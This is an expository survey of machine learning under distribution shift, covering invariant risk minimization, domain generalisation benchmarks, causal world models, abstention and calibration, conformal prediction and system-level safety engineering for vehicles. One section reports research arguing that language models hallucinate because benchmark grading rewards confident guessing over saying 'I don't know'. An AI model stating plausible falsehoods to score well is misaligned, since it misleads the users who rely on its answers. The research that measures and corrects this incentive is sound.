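The best-known test uses handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled digits 0–4 as 0 and digits 5–9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a model using shape alone can be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour agreed with the final label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, so a model using colour alone can be right 85% of the time on average in training. In the test environment, colour agreed with the label in only 10% of cases.

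Ordinary training produced a model with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, where random guessing would score 50%. IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, and a model that saw only grey digits scored 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM could distinguish colour from shape because shape was equally informative in both training environments, while colour was not. A red digit had an 80% chance of having label 1 in one environment and a 90% chance in the other, so no single rule for using colour was best in both.

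### When invariant training fails

The experiment had one misleading feature and two environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) asked how many environments IRM needs in general, given unlimited data from each. In their model, some hidden features keep a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of d_e others varies with the environment. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM recovers exactly the stable ones when there are more than d_e environments. With d_e or fewer, its solution uses unstable features. If 50 features of a scan, such as brightness and patient position, varied between hospitals, IRM would need data from at least 51 hospitals.

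The result is worse for non-linear mixtures, which are the reason for using neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor almost satisfies the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training environments. Yet once the environment is different enough, it acts like an ordinarily trained model on nearly all inputs, and its accuracy is close to zero if the misleading correlations reverse. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it. Low loss and a low penalty on the training environments are therefore no evidence that the objective has ruled out such a predictor, as it was meant to.

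Arjovsky and colleagues called their own requirement on the number of environments pessimistic, because two were often enough in their experiments. Even the results on the coloured digits depended on how the task was set up. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tested versions in which colour was the stable feature and shape the misleading one, and the practical form of IRM failed most clearly on these.

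Choosing λ and the other settings is also a problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) repeated the digits test, hiding each of the three environments in turn. When settings were chosen using data from the hidden environment, IRM averaged 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they were chosen using held-out data from the training environments, as an engineer would have to do, IRM averaged 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Models that use colour score better on held-out training data, so an engineer who relies on those scores chooses settings that disable IRM's protection against using colour.

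### Specialised methods against ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, ran the study that did the most to reduce enthusiasm for it. They studied *domain generalisation*, the task of learning from several domains and predicting in one the model has never seen. Published methods had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so nobody could compare their scores. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, with nine methods and seven image datasets, and trained 45,900 networks.

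When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The best method, CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of features across domains, scored 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point under any of their ways of choosing settings. Their ordinarily trained models also beat the best published results, probably because of a larger network, more augmentation and careful tuning. Some of the apparent gains reported earlier for specialised methods had come from comparison with weak baselines.

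Later comparisons mostly agree. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most methods did about as well as ordinary training on WILDS, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, although its own causally motivated design beat ordinary training on almost all the datasets it used. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran CORAL and ordinary training on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. CORAL's published score was slightly higher than that of ordinary training, but in the rerun CORAL scored 82.9% and ordinary training 84.1%. On a second dataset, CORAL led by about a point. These differences are small, and which method leads depends on the dataset and the laboratory, so they give an engineer no reason to prefer either method.

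Scores on DomainBed rose after 2020. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) credits the best results to techniques such as SWAD, which looks for solutions whose loss changes little when the parameters change slightly, and does not try to identify causes. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), ERM++, a better-tuned form of ordinary training, has since outperformed the recent specialised methods as well.

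Supporters of worst-case training can fairly object to how DomainBed scores methods. Its main score is an average over hidden domains, while these methods aim to improve the worst one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a method based on causal structure that was only competitive on average but had the highest worst-domain accuracy of the methods compared, which is the more relevant measure for a medical device. The choice of task matters too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves asked why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, when it would be easier to label a few cartoons, and suggested testing across hospitals and cities instead.

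### Does robustness require knowledge of causes?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the strongest theoretical argument that models must learn causes. Engineers already knew that a correct causal model is enough to make good decisions after a known change in the world. Richens and Everitt proved the converse, that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, whatever its design or training.

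The proof infers causal relationships from the agent's decisions. Suppose a doctor must choose whether to treat patients, knowing that one of two changes has happened to them. After change A, treatment brings a benefit a, and after change B, it does harm b. If A has probability p, the best doctor treats when pa is greater than (1 − p)b. If we slowly raise p and the decision flips at p = 0.25, then 0.25a = 0.75b, so a is three times b. With enough of these flipping points for enough changes, we can work out which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, even for variables the doctor never sees.

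The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent does well after every *local intervention*, a change that sets or transforms the value of one variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such changes. This must hold for all the environment's variables.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This is the easier case, so whatever knowledge it requires is also necessary when the change is unknown.
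- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, or there would be nothing to adapt to.
- The decision does not itself alter the environment. Diagnosis fits this condition, but driving does not.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions in which a variable has no effect on expected results.

If the agent is optimal, the recovered model is exact for every variable that influences the outcome. If the agent falls short of the best possible outcome by a small δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt expected the finding to extend to decisions that alter the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, claims this extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

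The first assumption is very demanding. A sepsis alarm that has to keep working under two or three kinds of change needs only part of the causal model, or perhaps only a few stable correlations. The theorem also doesn't support choosing IRM over broad training data, because it holds however the agent learned. A large pretrained network that adapted to every change the theorem covers would also have learned the causal model.

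A learner generally can't tell from passively collected records of two variables, such as a disease and a symptom, which one causes the other. Yet the right prediction after a change to one of them depends on which is the cause. More records of the same kind do not help. The learner needs data from changed conditions or outside knowledge of how the world works.

### Causal features in real tables of data

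If causal relations are stable, a model that uses only causes of the outcome as inputs should lose less accuracy when it moves to a new population. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research to sort the inputs into causes and effects. In the diabetes task, education and past smoking counted as causes, while high blood pressure and heart disease counted as effects. They put obesity in a wider "arguably causal" group because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.

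In all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs were more accurate than models with only the causes, in both familiar and new domains. They also lost no more accuracy when moved to a new domain. Adding effects of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in new domains, and IRM and similar methods typically did no better than standard models that used only the causal inputs. Some comparisons were uneven. For hospital deaths, the causal model had five inputs and the full model had 7,491. But the arguably causal set for that task had 1,445 inputs, and models limited to arguably causal inputs did not outperform the full models on any task.

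In theory, causal methods perform best against arbitrarily large changes to the inputs when all the causes are recorded. Nastl and Hardt do not think they have refuted this theory, but they conclude that real tabular data seldom meet its conditions and that its supporters should produce real datasets on which causal methods succeed.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that Nastl and Hardt's causal labels were suspect. In the three datasets they examined, several inputs labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relation to the outcome. A true and complete set of causes should have a stable relation to the outcome, so either the labels were wrong or unrecorded causes were interfering. Many of the inputs labelled non-causal hardly shifted, so leaving them out of a model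 would be a mistake.

They also simulated a case where a model that uses only causes predicts better. The outcome is y = ax + s·b·r + noise, where x is the cause, r stands for the non-causal inputs, and s is 1 in training but can become −1 later. With a single r, a and b set to 1, and a variance of 1 for x, r and the noise, the full model, which uses both x and r, has a squared error of 1 while s is 1 and 5 when s is −1. The causal model, which uses only x, has an error of 2 either way, so its average error is lower only if the chance of a reversal is above one in four. A hospital that cares most about its worst year might still choose the causal model when a reversal is less likely than that.

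This reply explains the results well, but the practical advice still fails. If experts who can consult the medical literature pick "causes" that turn out to be unstable, an engineer can't rely on the causal label to find inputs that will stay predictive.

### Partial causal knowledge and a few new labels

In more recent work, causality researchers accept much of this. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ordinary training often performs best on realistic benchmarks. The available domains usually do not show which features are stable, and a model limited to stable features may predict poorly where people want to use it.

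They propose using causal knowledge to shortlist candidate models. Suppose a model that predicts skin cancer moves to a population with different skin tones. Engineers know that one symptom will look different, but are unsure about another. They can train one model on the causes alone and another that adds the second symptom, then use a small number of labelled patients from the new population to choose between them.

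For linear models, Kostin and colleagues proved that the number of patients this takes is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the candidates' errors in the new population, and that no method can reliably do with fewer. Large shifts tend to increase Δ, so causal knowledge helps most when conditions change a lot. Learning d weights from the new population alone to within an error ε takes on the order of d/ε labelled cases. In good cases, the shortlist reduces this to the order of d. With 20 inputs and ε at 0.1, that would be about 20 patients instead of 200, ignoring constants.

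The other methods have no such easy source of correction, and they need a lot of information. Group DRO needs group labels, and IRM needs data divided by environment. Only eight of Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks had enough separate domains to run the specialised methods. Methods that learn causal structure may need controlled interventions, which the National Academies point out can be hard to arrange in safety-critical work. For example, researchers cannot ethically give patients the wrong drug or drive cars into crowds to collect data.

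The National Academies also warn that a single model built to withstand every condition may be "extremely conservative" and perform poorly. For example, a car with a braking system trained for black ice would drive very slowly on a dry road. The Academies suggest research on combining robustness with real-time adaptation, such as switching between models as conditions change.

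## The view that models should measure their uncertainty and decline to answer

A model will get some cases wrong however carefully engineers choose its data and training objective. Many researchers would accept those errors if the model flagged them. A scan-reading model that marks a tenth of its scans as doubtful, and is nearly always right about the rest, may be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that does not show which answers are doubtful. To flag doubtful cases, a model needs a sound estimate of its own uncertainty and a rule for *abstention*, or declining to answer, usually so that a person or another system decides.

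The rule for when to decline is simple if the model's probabilities are right. Most of the research is about how to get good probabilities, or how to decide without them.

### When an answer is worth the risk

C. K. Chow worked out the optimal rule in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so the model should

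answer if p > 1 − c, and otherwise abstain

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2 and two possible answers, yes and no. The model answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. It does not need the exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96 are both above 0.8 and lead to the same answer.

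When some errors are worse than others, the model calculates the expected loss of each answer and abstains if every answer has a higher expected loss than abstaining. For example, suppose missing a cancer has a loss of 100, a false alarm has a loss of 5, and referring the scan to a radiologist has a loss of 2. If the probability of cancer is p, clearing the patient has an expected loss of 100p and raising the alarm has an expected loss of 5(1 − p). Referral therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is between 2% and 60%, so the model should refer a scan with a 5% probability of cancer even though the patient is probably healthy.

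Such costs are often hard to state, because a missed cancer and a radiologist's time have no common unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, studied two ways to avoid stating the cost of abstaining. An engineer can set a limit on the error rate among answered cases and answer as many as possible, or fix the share of cases to answer and make the error rate among them as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of rule is optimal for both aims and for Chow's: answer when the expected cost of error is below a threshold, and abstain when it is above. (Cases exactly at the threshold may need a random choice.)

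Answering only the safer cases is called *selective prediction*. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and is wrong on 6 of the 600 where it is most confident, 30 of the next 250 and 54 of the last 150. If it answers all 1,000, its error rate is 9%. Declining the last 150 lowers the rate to 4.2%, and answering only the first 600 lowers it to 1%.

A model can pick out the safest 600 scans if it ranks them correctly by risk. Chow's rule also requires calibrated probabilities, because it compares each scan's estimated risk of error with a threshold set by the stated penalties for errors and abstentions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

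*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. In *ambiguity rejection*, the model declines because the input falls in a region of the data where it cannot recover the right answer. Two diseases may look the same on a scan, or the model may be too simple for the pattern. In either case, more data of the same kind would not help. In *novelty rejection*, the model declines because the input is unlike anything in the training data. Engineers can catch novel inputs by putting a separate filter in front of the model, even if the model is already in use. But the filter never sees the model's output, so it usually cannot detect ambiguity.

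### Why language models guess

A chatbot could follow Chow's rule by saying "I don't know" when it is unsure. Instead, chatbots sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, called *hallucinations*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination starts during training on text and persists because of how developers grade their models.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from regular patterns, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday that way. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error rate for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contains no errors. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities for text are roughly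 calibrated, which pretraining encourages.

Later training could teach the model to admit such gaps, but ordinary grading discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing always gives a higher average score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers choose and adjust models partly based on these scores.

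Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right loses a point on average, while one that is 95% likely to be right gains half a point.

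This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a correct answer, "I don't know" loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points. The loss from abstaining is therefore 1 − t times the loss from an error, so c = 1 − t, and the model should answer when p is above 1 − c = t. Ordinary grading sets t to zero, so abstaining loses as many points as an error.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, reports a test of four leading 2025 models on 4,326 factual questions. Each model was tested with and without a simple safeguard, in which it answers twice and abstains if it finds that the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, and GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated that an error would lose one point, the safeguard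 raised every score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

The test supports the claim about incentives, because changing the scoring reversed which version of each model looked better. It does not show that adopting the new scoring will lead developers to produce models that make fewer false statements in ordinary use. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users seldom say how confident an answer must be. The scoring also treats a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose alike unless someone sets a different t for each. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. This is true of models that can tell when they are uncertain,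 and better grading gives developers a reason to build them.

### Correcting overconfidence with one number

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible answer. A formula called the softmax turns these scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Normally T, the *temperature*, is 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the resulting probabilities had become too high as networks grew. On a task that involved sorting pictures into 100 categories, a small network with an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

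The training loss is the likely cause of this overconfidence. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further by becoming more confident about them. In one training run, the network's error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Fine-tuned language models show a similar pattern. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that calibration error was lowest early in training or fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only marginally.

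Guo and colleagues recommended a repair called *temperature scaling*, which adjusts T without changing the network. Suppose three answers have logits 4, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 94%, 5% and 2% (rounded), and at T = 2 they are 74%, 16% and 10%. The order stays the same, so the model gives the same answers with less confidence. Engineers choose the T that minimises the loss on labelled examples the network was not trained on. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that at the best T, the average loss predicted by the model's own probabilities equals its actual average loss. It also proves that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes which answer ranks first.

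The method fits only one number, so it needs few labelled examples, but it can go wrong if there are too few. If the model gets them all right, the best temperature is zero, which makes the model certain of everything. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by forbidding temperatures below 1.

Temperature scaling measures how overconfident a model is on average but does not identify which cases are doubtful. If there are only two possible answers, it cannot change the ranking of cases by confidence, so a model that answers only its most confident 60% will answer the same cases before and after scaling. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) found that, for software that traces blood vessels in retinal images, temperature scaling did not improve the choice of which pixels to pass to a person. The chosen temperature also suits only data like the examples used to fit it.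 The National Academies advise calibrating to the data a system meets after deployment, which is easy where the right answers arrive quickly, as when a driverless car's forecast of a pedestrian's path can be checked within seconds.

### Measuring disagreement

A single network may assign a high probability to an answer only because of chance variation in its training. Several methods check for this by comparing different versions of the prediction.

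*Bayesian* methods start from the idea that the data never single out one correct set of parameters, θ. They give every possible set a probability in the light of the data and average the predictions:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | data) dθ

The integral is too large to compute for a modern network, so engineers approximate it, most commonly with *Monte Carlo dropout*. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers keep doing this when the model is in use and run the same input many times (30 in Maganti's study). The spread of the answers measures how much the prediction depends on particular parts of the network.

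*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed a non-Bayesian alternative. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and average their probabilities. Disagreement between the networks shows how much an answer depends on where training started. The compute needed to train and run the model grows with the number of networks.

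*Test-time augmentation* needs only one network. Engineers flip or rotate the input, run the network on each copy and compare the predictions. A blood vessel is still a blood vessel when the picture is upside down, so a prediction that changes with the angle is suspect. The method measures sensitivity to changes that should not matter, rather than uncertainty about the network's parameters.

Researchers often summarise the disagreement between runs as *mutual information*, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual runs' predictions. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a prediction, from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for an even chance of yes or no. If half the runs give 90% and half give 10%, the average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each run's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.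 Like the variance measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information is zero whenever all the runs agree, even if they are all wrong.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Scores for *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ from the training data in some way that may affect the model, are meant to detect cases where agreement is misleading. The common scores measure different things.

| Score | What it measures |
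|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | How far the leading answer is ahead of the others |
| Energy, −log Σ exp(z_k) | How strong the evidence is for all the known answers together |
| Distance in feature space | How far the input lies from training examples, as the network represents them |
| Density under a generative model | How probable the input itself is, whatever its label |

The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so a picture with logits 10 and 5 and one with logits 2 and −3 both get a top probability of 99.3%. But their energies are about −10 and −2. The second picture shows much weaker evidence for either class, so it may belong to neither.

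Distance scores use the network's internal features rather than raw pixels, so they depend on what the network has learned. The National Academies point out that a system can detect a novel object only if its features represent that object differently from the known ones. A network trained to tell cars from lorries may have learned little beyond size and wheels. It could then represent a horse-drawn carriage as a car, and the distance score would be too low to flag the carriage as novel.

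None of these scores is guaranteed to catch unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, because they have familiar inputs to test. But they cannot work out in the same way how many unfamiliar inputs will also pass, because that depends on which ones the model encounters.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed *conformal prediction* from the late 1990s. The method outputs a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, called the *coverage*, even if the model's probabilities are wrong. The set is larger for doubtful cases.

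Suppose a model uses photographs of skin to assign probabilities to three diagnoses: mole, melanoma and keratosis (a harmless growth). A clinic wants 80% coverage and has nine patients with known diagnoses who were not in the model's training data.

1. **Score each patient.** The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly. In order, the nine scores are 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.16, 0.22, 0.31, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.85.
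2. **Find the quantile.** With n patients and an allowed miss rate α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70.
3. **Build the set for a new patient.** Include every diagnosis whose score would be at most 0.70, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives a new patient probabilities of 90% for mole, 7% for melanoma and 3% for keratosis, the set contains only mole. If they are 52%, 41% and 7%, the set contains mole and melanoma. If they are 34%, 33% and 33%, it contains all three.

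The guarantee comes from counting. Put the new patient's score for the true diagnosis together with the nine old scores. If the ten patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places (leaving ties aside). The set misses the true diagnosis only if the new score is in one of the top two places, which happens 20% of the time. In general:

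P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

and without ties the coverage is at most 1/(n + 1) above that. A poor model keeps the guarantee but produces large, uninformative sets. So can a small calibration set. For 95% coverage the clinic would need the score at position 9.5, rounded up to 10, and it has only nine. The method must then include every diagnosis for every patient.

This guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration patients as well as over new patients. One clinic's nine calibration patients may be unusually easy to predict, and its prediction sets will then be too small for as long as it calibrates on those patients. For continuous scores, coverage varies between clinics around an average of 80%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 1,000 calibration patients and a target of 90%, the standard deviation is about one point.

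Coverage also differs from accuracy among answered cases. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and the model answers only when its prediction set contains exactly one. Of 1,000 patients, 400 get a single diagnosis and 600 get both. At 90% coverage, the sets miss the true diagnosis for 100 patients. A set with both diagnoses cannot miss, so all 100 errors are among the 400 answers, and a quarter of the answers are wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to guarantee error rates for classifiers that can abstain, which requires a calculation of this kind as well as the coverage.

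### An average over patients

Even with perfect data, 90% coverage is an average across patients, and an individual patient's chance of a correct set can be much lower. If 90% of patients have common skin types with 95% coverage, and the other 10% have rare skin types with 45% coverage, the average is still 90%.

A better conformal method cannot fully solve this problem. Earlier work had shown that, for inputs that vary continuously, no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that a weaker guarantee is nearly as hard to achieve. Suppose a clinic wants 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of its patients, however anyone might define the group. It could raise its overall coverage to 99.5%. The sets would then miss 0.5% of patients, and even if all the misses fell in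 one group of 5%, that group would still have 90% coverage. Barber and colleagues showed that no method that works for all data distributions can do substantially better, and sets with 99.5% coverage are often too large to be useful.

The result concerns all possible groups, but a clinic can still give guarantees for a short list of groups named in advance, for example by calibrating separately for each one. In 2025 Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès published a method that extends this to groups that overlap, such as women and people over 65.

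Guaranteeing reliability for more groups takes more data, and Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how much for a related guarantee. In their example, a model answers only when confident, and its true error rate on answered cases is 5%. An engineer wants to certify that the rate is below 10%, with a 5% risk of any false certificate and an 80% chance that a given group passes. This takes 179 answered cases with known labels for one group, or 450 per group for 50 groups. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407. Splitting patients into more groups is therefore practical when the model's error rate is well below the target. If the rate is only just below it, rare groups may have too few cases for a valid certificate.

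### Conformal prediction when conditions change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, because a new patient's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the earlier patients' scores. Researchers have developed three main fixes, each of which replaces exchangeability with another assumption.

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues adapted importance weighting to conformal prediction in 2019. Suppose the two hardest of the nine skin patients, with scores of 0.70 and 0.85, were the only ones over 65. Older people made up a quarter of the population these patients came from, but they make up half of the population where the clinic will now use the model. Each older patient therefore gets a weight of 2 and each younger one a weight of ⅔. The new patient is weighted by age in the same way and is assigned an infinitely high score because the true diagnosis is unknown. The clinic then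 adds up the weights, starting from the lowest score, and takes the first score at which the sum reaches 80% of the total weight. For a new patient in either age group, this score is 0.85 rather than 0.70, so the sets now include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

The coverage guarantee then holds for the new population if the change is a pure covariate shift and the weights are exactly right. If the new patient is of a type that was very rare in the calibration data, their weight is so large that the set includes every diagnosis, a safeguard that the weighted estimate of average error lacked. But someone has to know the weights. The method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès relaxes this requirement because its guarantee holds for every reweighting in a family that the engineer specifies in advance, so no one needs to know which one will occur.

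Gibbs and Candès took a different approach in 2021, which assumes nothing about how the data change but requires the right answer after each prediction. The method adjusts the allowed miss rate as it goes:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − miss)

Here α is the target miss rate, miss is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.005, each miss lowers the allowed rate by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises the rate by 0.0005.

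The proof takes two steps. Once the allowed rate falls below 0 the set includes everything and cannot miss, and once it rises above 1 the set is empty and must miss, so the rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the adjustments over N predictions gives

average miss rate − α = (α_first − α_last) / (γN)

The numerator is never much larger than 1, so the gap shrinks as N grows. If the allowed rate starts at 10%, the average is within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions and within 1.8 points after 10,000. A larger step brings the average close to the target sooner but makes the sets vary more in size. In 2025 Anastasios Angelopoulos, Michael Jordan and Ryan Tibshirani extended this argument from coverage to other long-run averages, such as a forecaster's bias.

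This guarantee holds under any shift, even a deliberate attack, but it ensures very little at any particular moment. A method that output every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would fully satisfy it. The guarantee also suits only tasks with fast feedback. A weather forecaster learns the answer the next day, whereas a scan reader may not learn of a missed cancer for years.

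In 2023 Barber and colleagues asked how much coverage remains if nobody corrects for the shift exactly. Their method gives each past case i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance and usually larger for recent cases, and the new case a weight of 1. With v_i for w_i divided by the sum of all the weights, including the new case's,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ v_i d_i

where d_i measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if case i and the new case swapped places. If the cases are independent, d_i is at most twice the *total variation distance* between their distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event.

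Suppose this distance grows by at most 0.001 with each case, and a hospital sets a threshold for 90% coverage using its last 1,000 patients. If all the patients count equally, the bound guarantees only about 15% coverage. If each patient counts 5% less than the one after, it guarantees 86%. But the threshold then depends mainly on the latest few dozen patients, so it varies more by chance.

The bound does not require exchangeability, but calculating its value requires a limit on how fast conditions change. A hospital cannot get that limit from its old records, which show only how fast conditions changed in the past. If it replaces all its scanners overnight, the distance to every earlier patient may suddenly increase, and the bound may guarantee nothing for the first patients scanned on the new machines.

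## The view that safety must come from the system around the model

The approaches described so far try to improve the model's answers or its estimate of its own uncertainty, and all of them can fail when conditions change. Many safety engineers therefore assume that the model will sometimes be wrong, perhaps with high confidence, and design the rest of the system so that the model's errors do no harm. For example, a slow warehouse robot with a bumper that cuts the motors on contact does not have to recognise a person to avoid crushing one.

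The National Academies take this position in their 2025 report. They write that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect" and that designers must allow for this. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, a talk to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Dietterich (2025) described how learned components could fit into the process engineers already use for dangerous machines.

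### From operating conditions to a tolerable error rate

The process starts with the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which the system should work. For a driver-assistance system, these might be motorways in daylight and good weather. Engineers divide the domain into scenarios, such as merging into traffic or turning across a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario they list the possible hazards and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They also need a level of risk that society will accept. Dietterich's example is one death per 100 million hours for a lorry on a motorway.

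Engineers can turn a limit for the whole vehicle into a limit for one component. Suppose ten hazards share the lorry's risk equally, so each may cause one death per billion hours, and one of these hazards is failing to detect a stopped vehicle. If the lorry meets a stopped vehicle once every 1,000 hours, and one missed detection in ten kills someone, the tolerable miss rate p satisfies

(1/1,000) × p × (1/10) = 1/1,000,000,000

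so p is 1 in 100,000. The answer depends on the domain. If the operator starts sending the lorry through roadworks, where it meets stopped vehicles ten times as often, the same detector will cause ten times as many deaths.

### Collecting data for each scenario

Dietterich contrasts this process with the usual practice in machine learning of gathering data from as many sources as possible, often data collected for other purposes. This practice does not ensure that the data cover the domain. Dietterich wants engineers to collect data deliberately for every scenario, guided by the risk in each.

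The aim is accuracy that does not depend on how often each scenario occurs. If scenario s makes up a share p_s of use, and the model's error rate in it is e_s, then

overall error = Σ p_s e_s ≤ the largest e_s

whatever the mix of scenarios. As with group DRO, the protection does not extend to a scenario that nobody listed.

Nobody can write down in full how to recognise a pedestrian, so the National Academies treat the training examples as the component's specification. Designers have to state how many examples each scenario needs and how they must vary. They can estimate the number from a *learning curve*, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data. Suppose the error falls from 4% with 1,000 examples to 2% with 4,000, and keeps halving whenever the data quadruple. Reaching the lorry's limit of 1 in 100,000 would then take about 16 billion examples. It may be cheaper to accept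 a less accurate detector and spend the money on protection elsewhere in the system. The National Academies expect designers to weigh these costs when they set each component's target.

### Checking the model between its training examples

A separate team then verifies the model with data the team has collected itself, measuring the error in every scenario. The team should also check whether the model relies on shortcuts, for example by changing the background of a picture to see whether the answer changes.

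Even a large test set leaves gaps between its examples. Dietterich proposes checking how far the model departs from a straight line between neighbouring training examples. For a model f and neighbours x₁ and x₂, the engineer finds

max over α from 0 to 1 of | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

Suppose a model chooses a braking force between 0 and 1 from the distance to an obstacle. It gives 0.6 at 20 metres and 0.4 at 30 metres, so a straight line between these points gives 0.5 at 25 metres. If the model's output at 25 metres were 0.48, it would differ from the line by 0.02, but an output of 0.05 would differ by 0.45 and reveal a dangerous dip. Engineers could find this dip without a labelled example at 25 metres, then collect more data around that distance.

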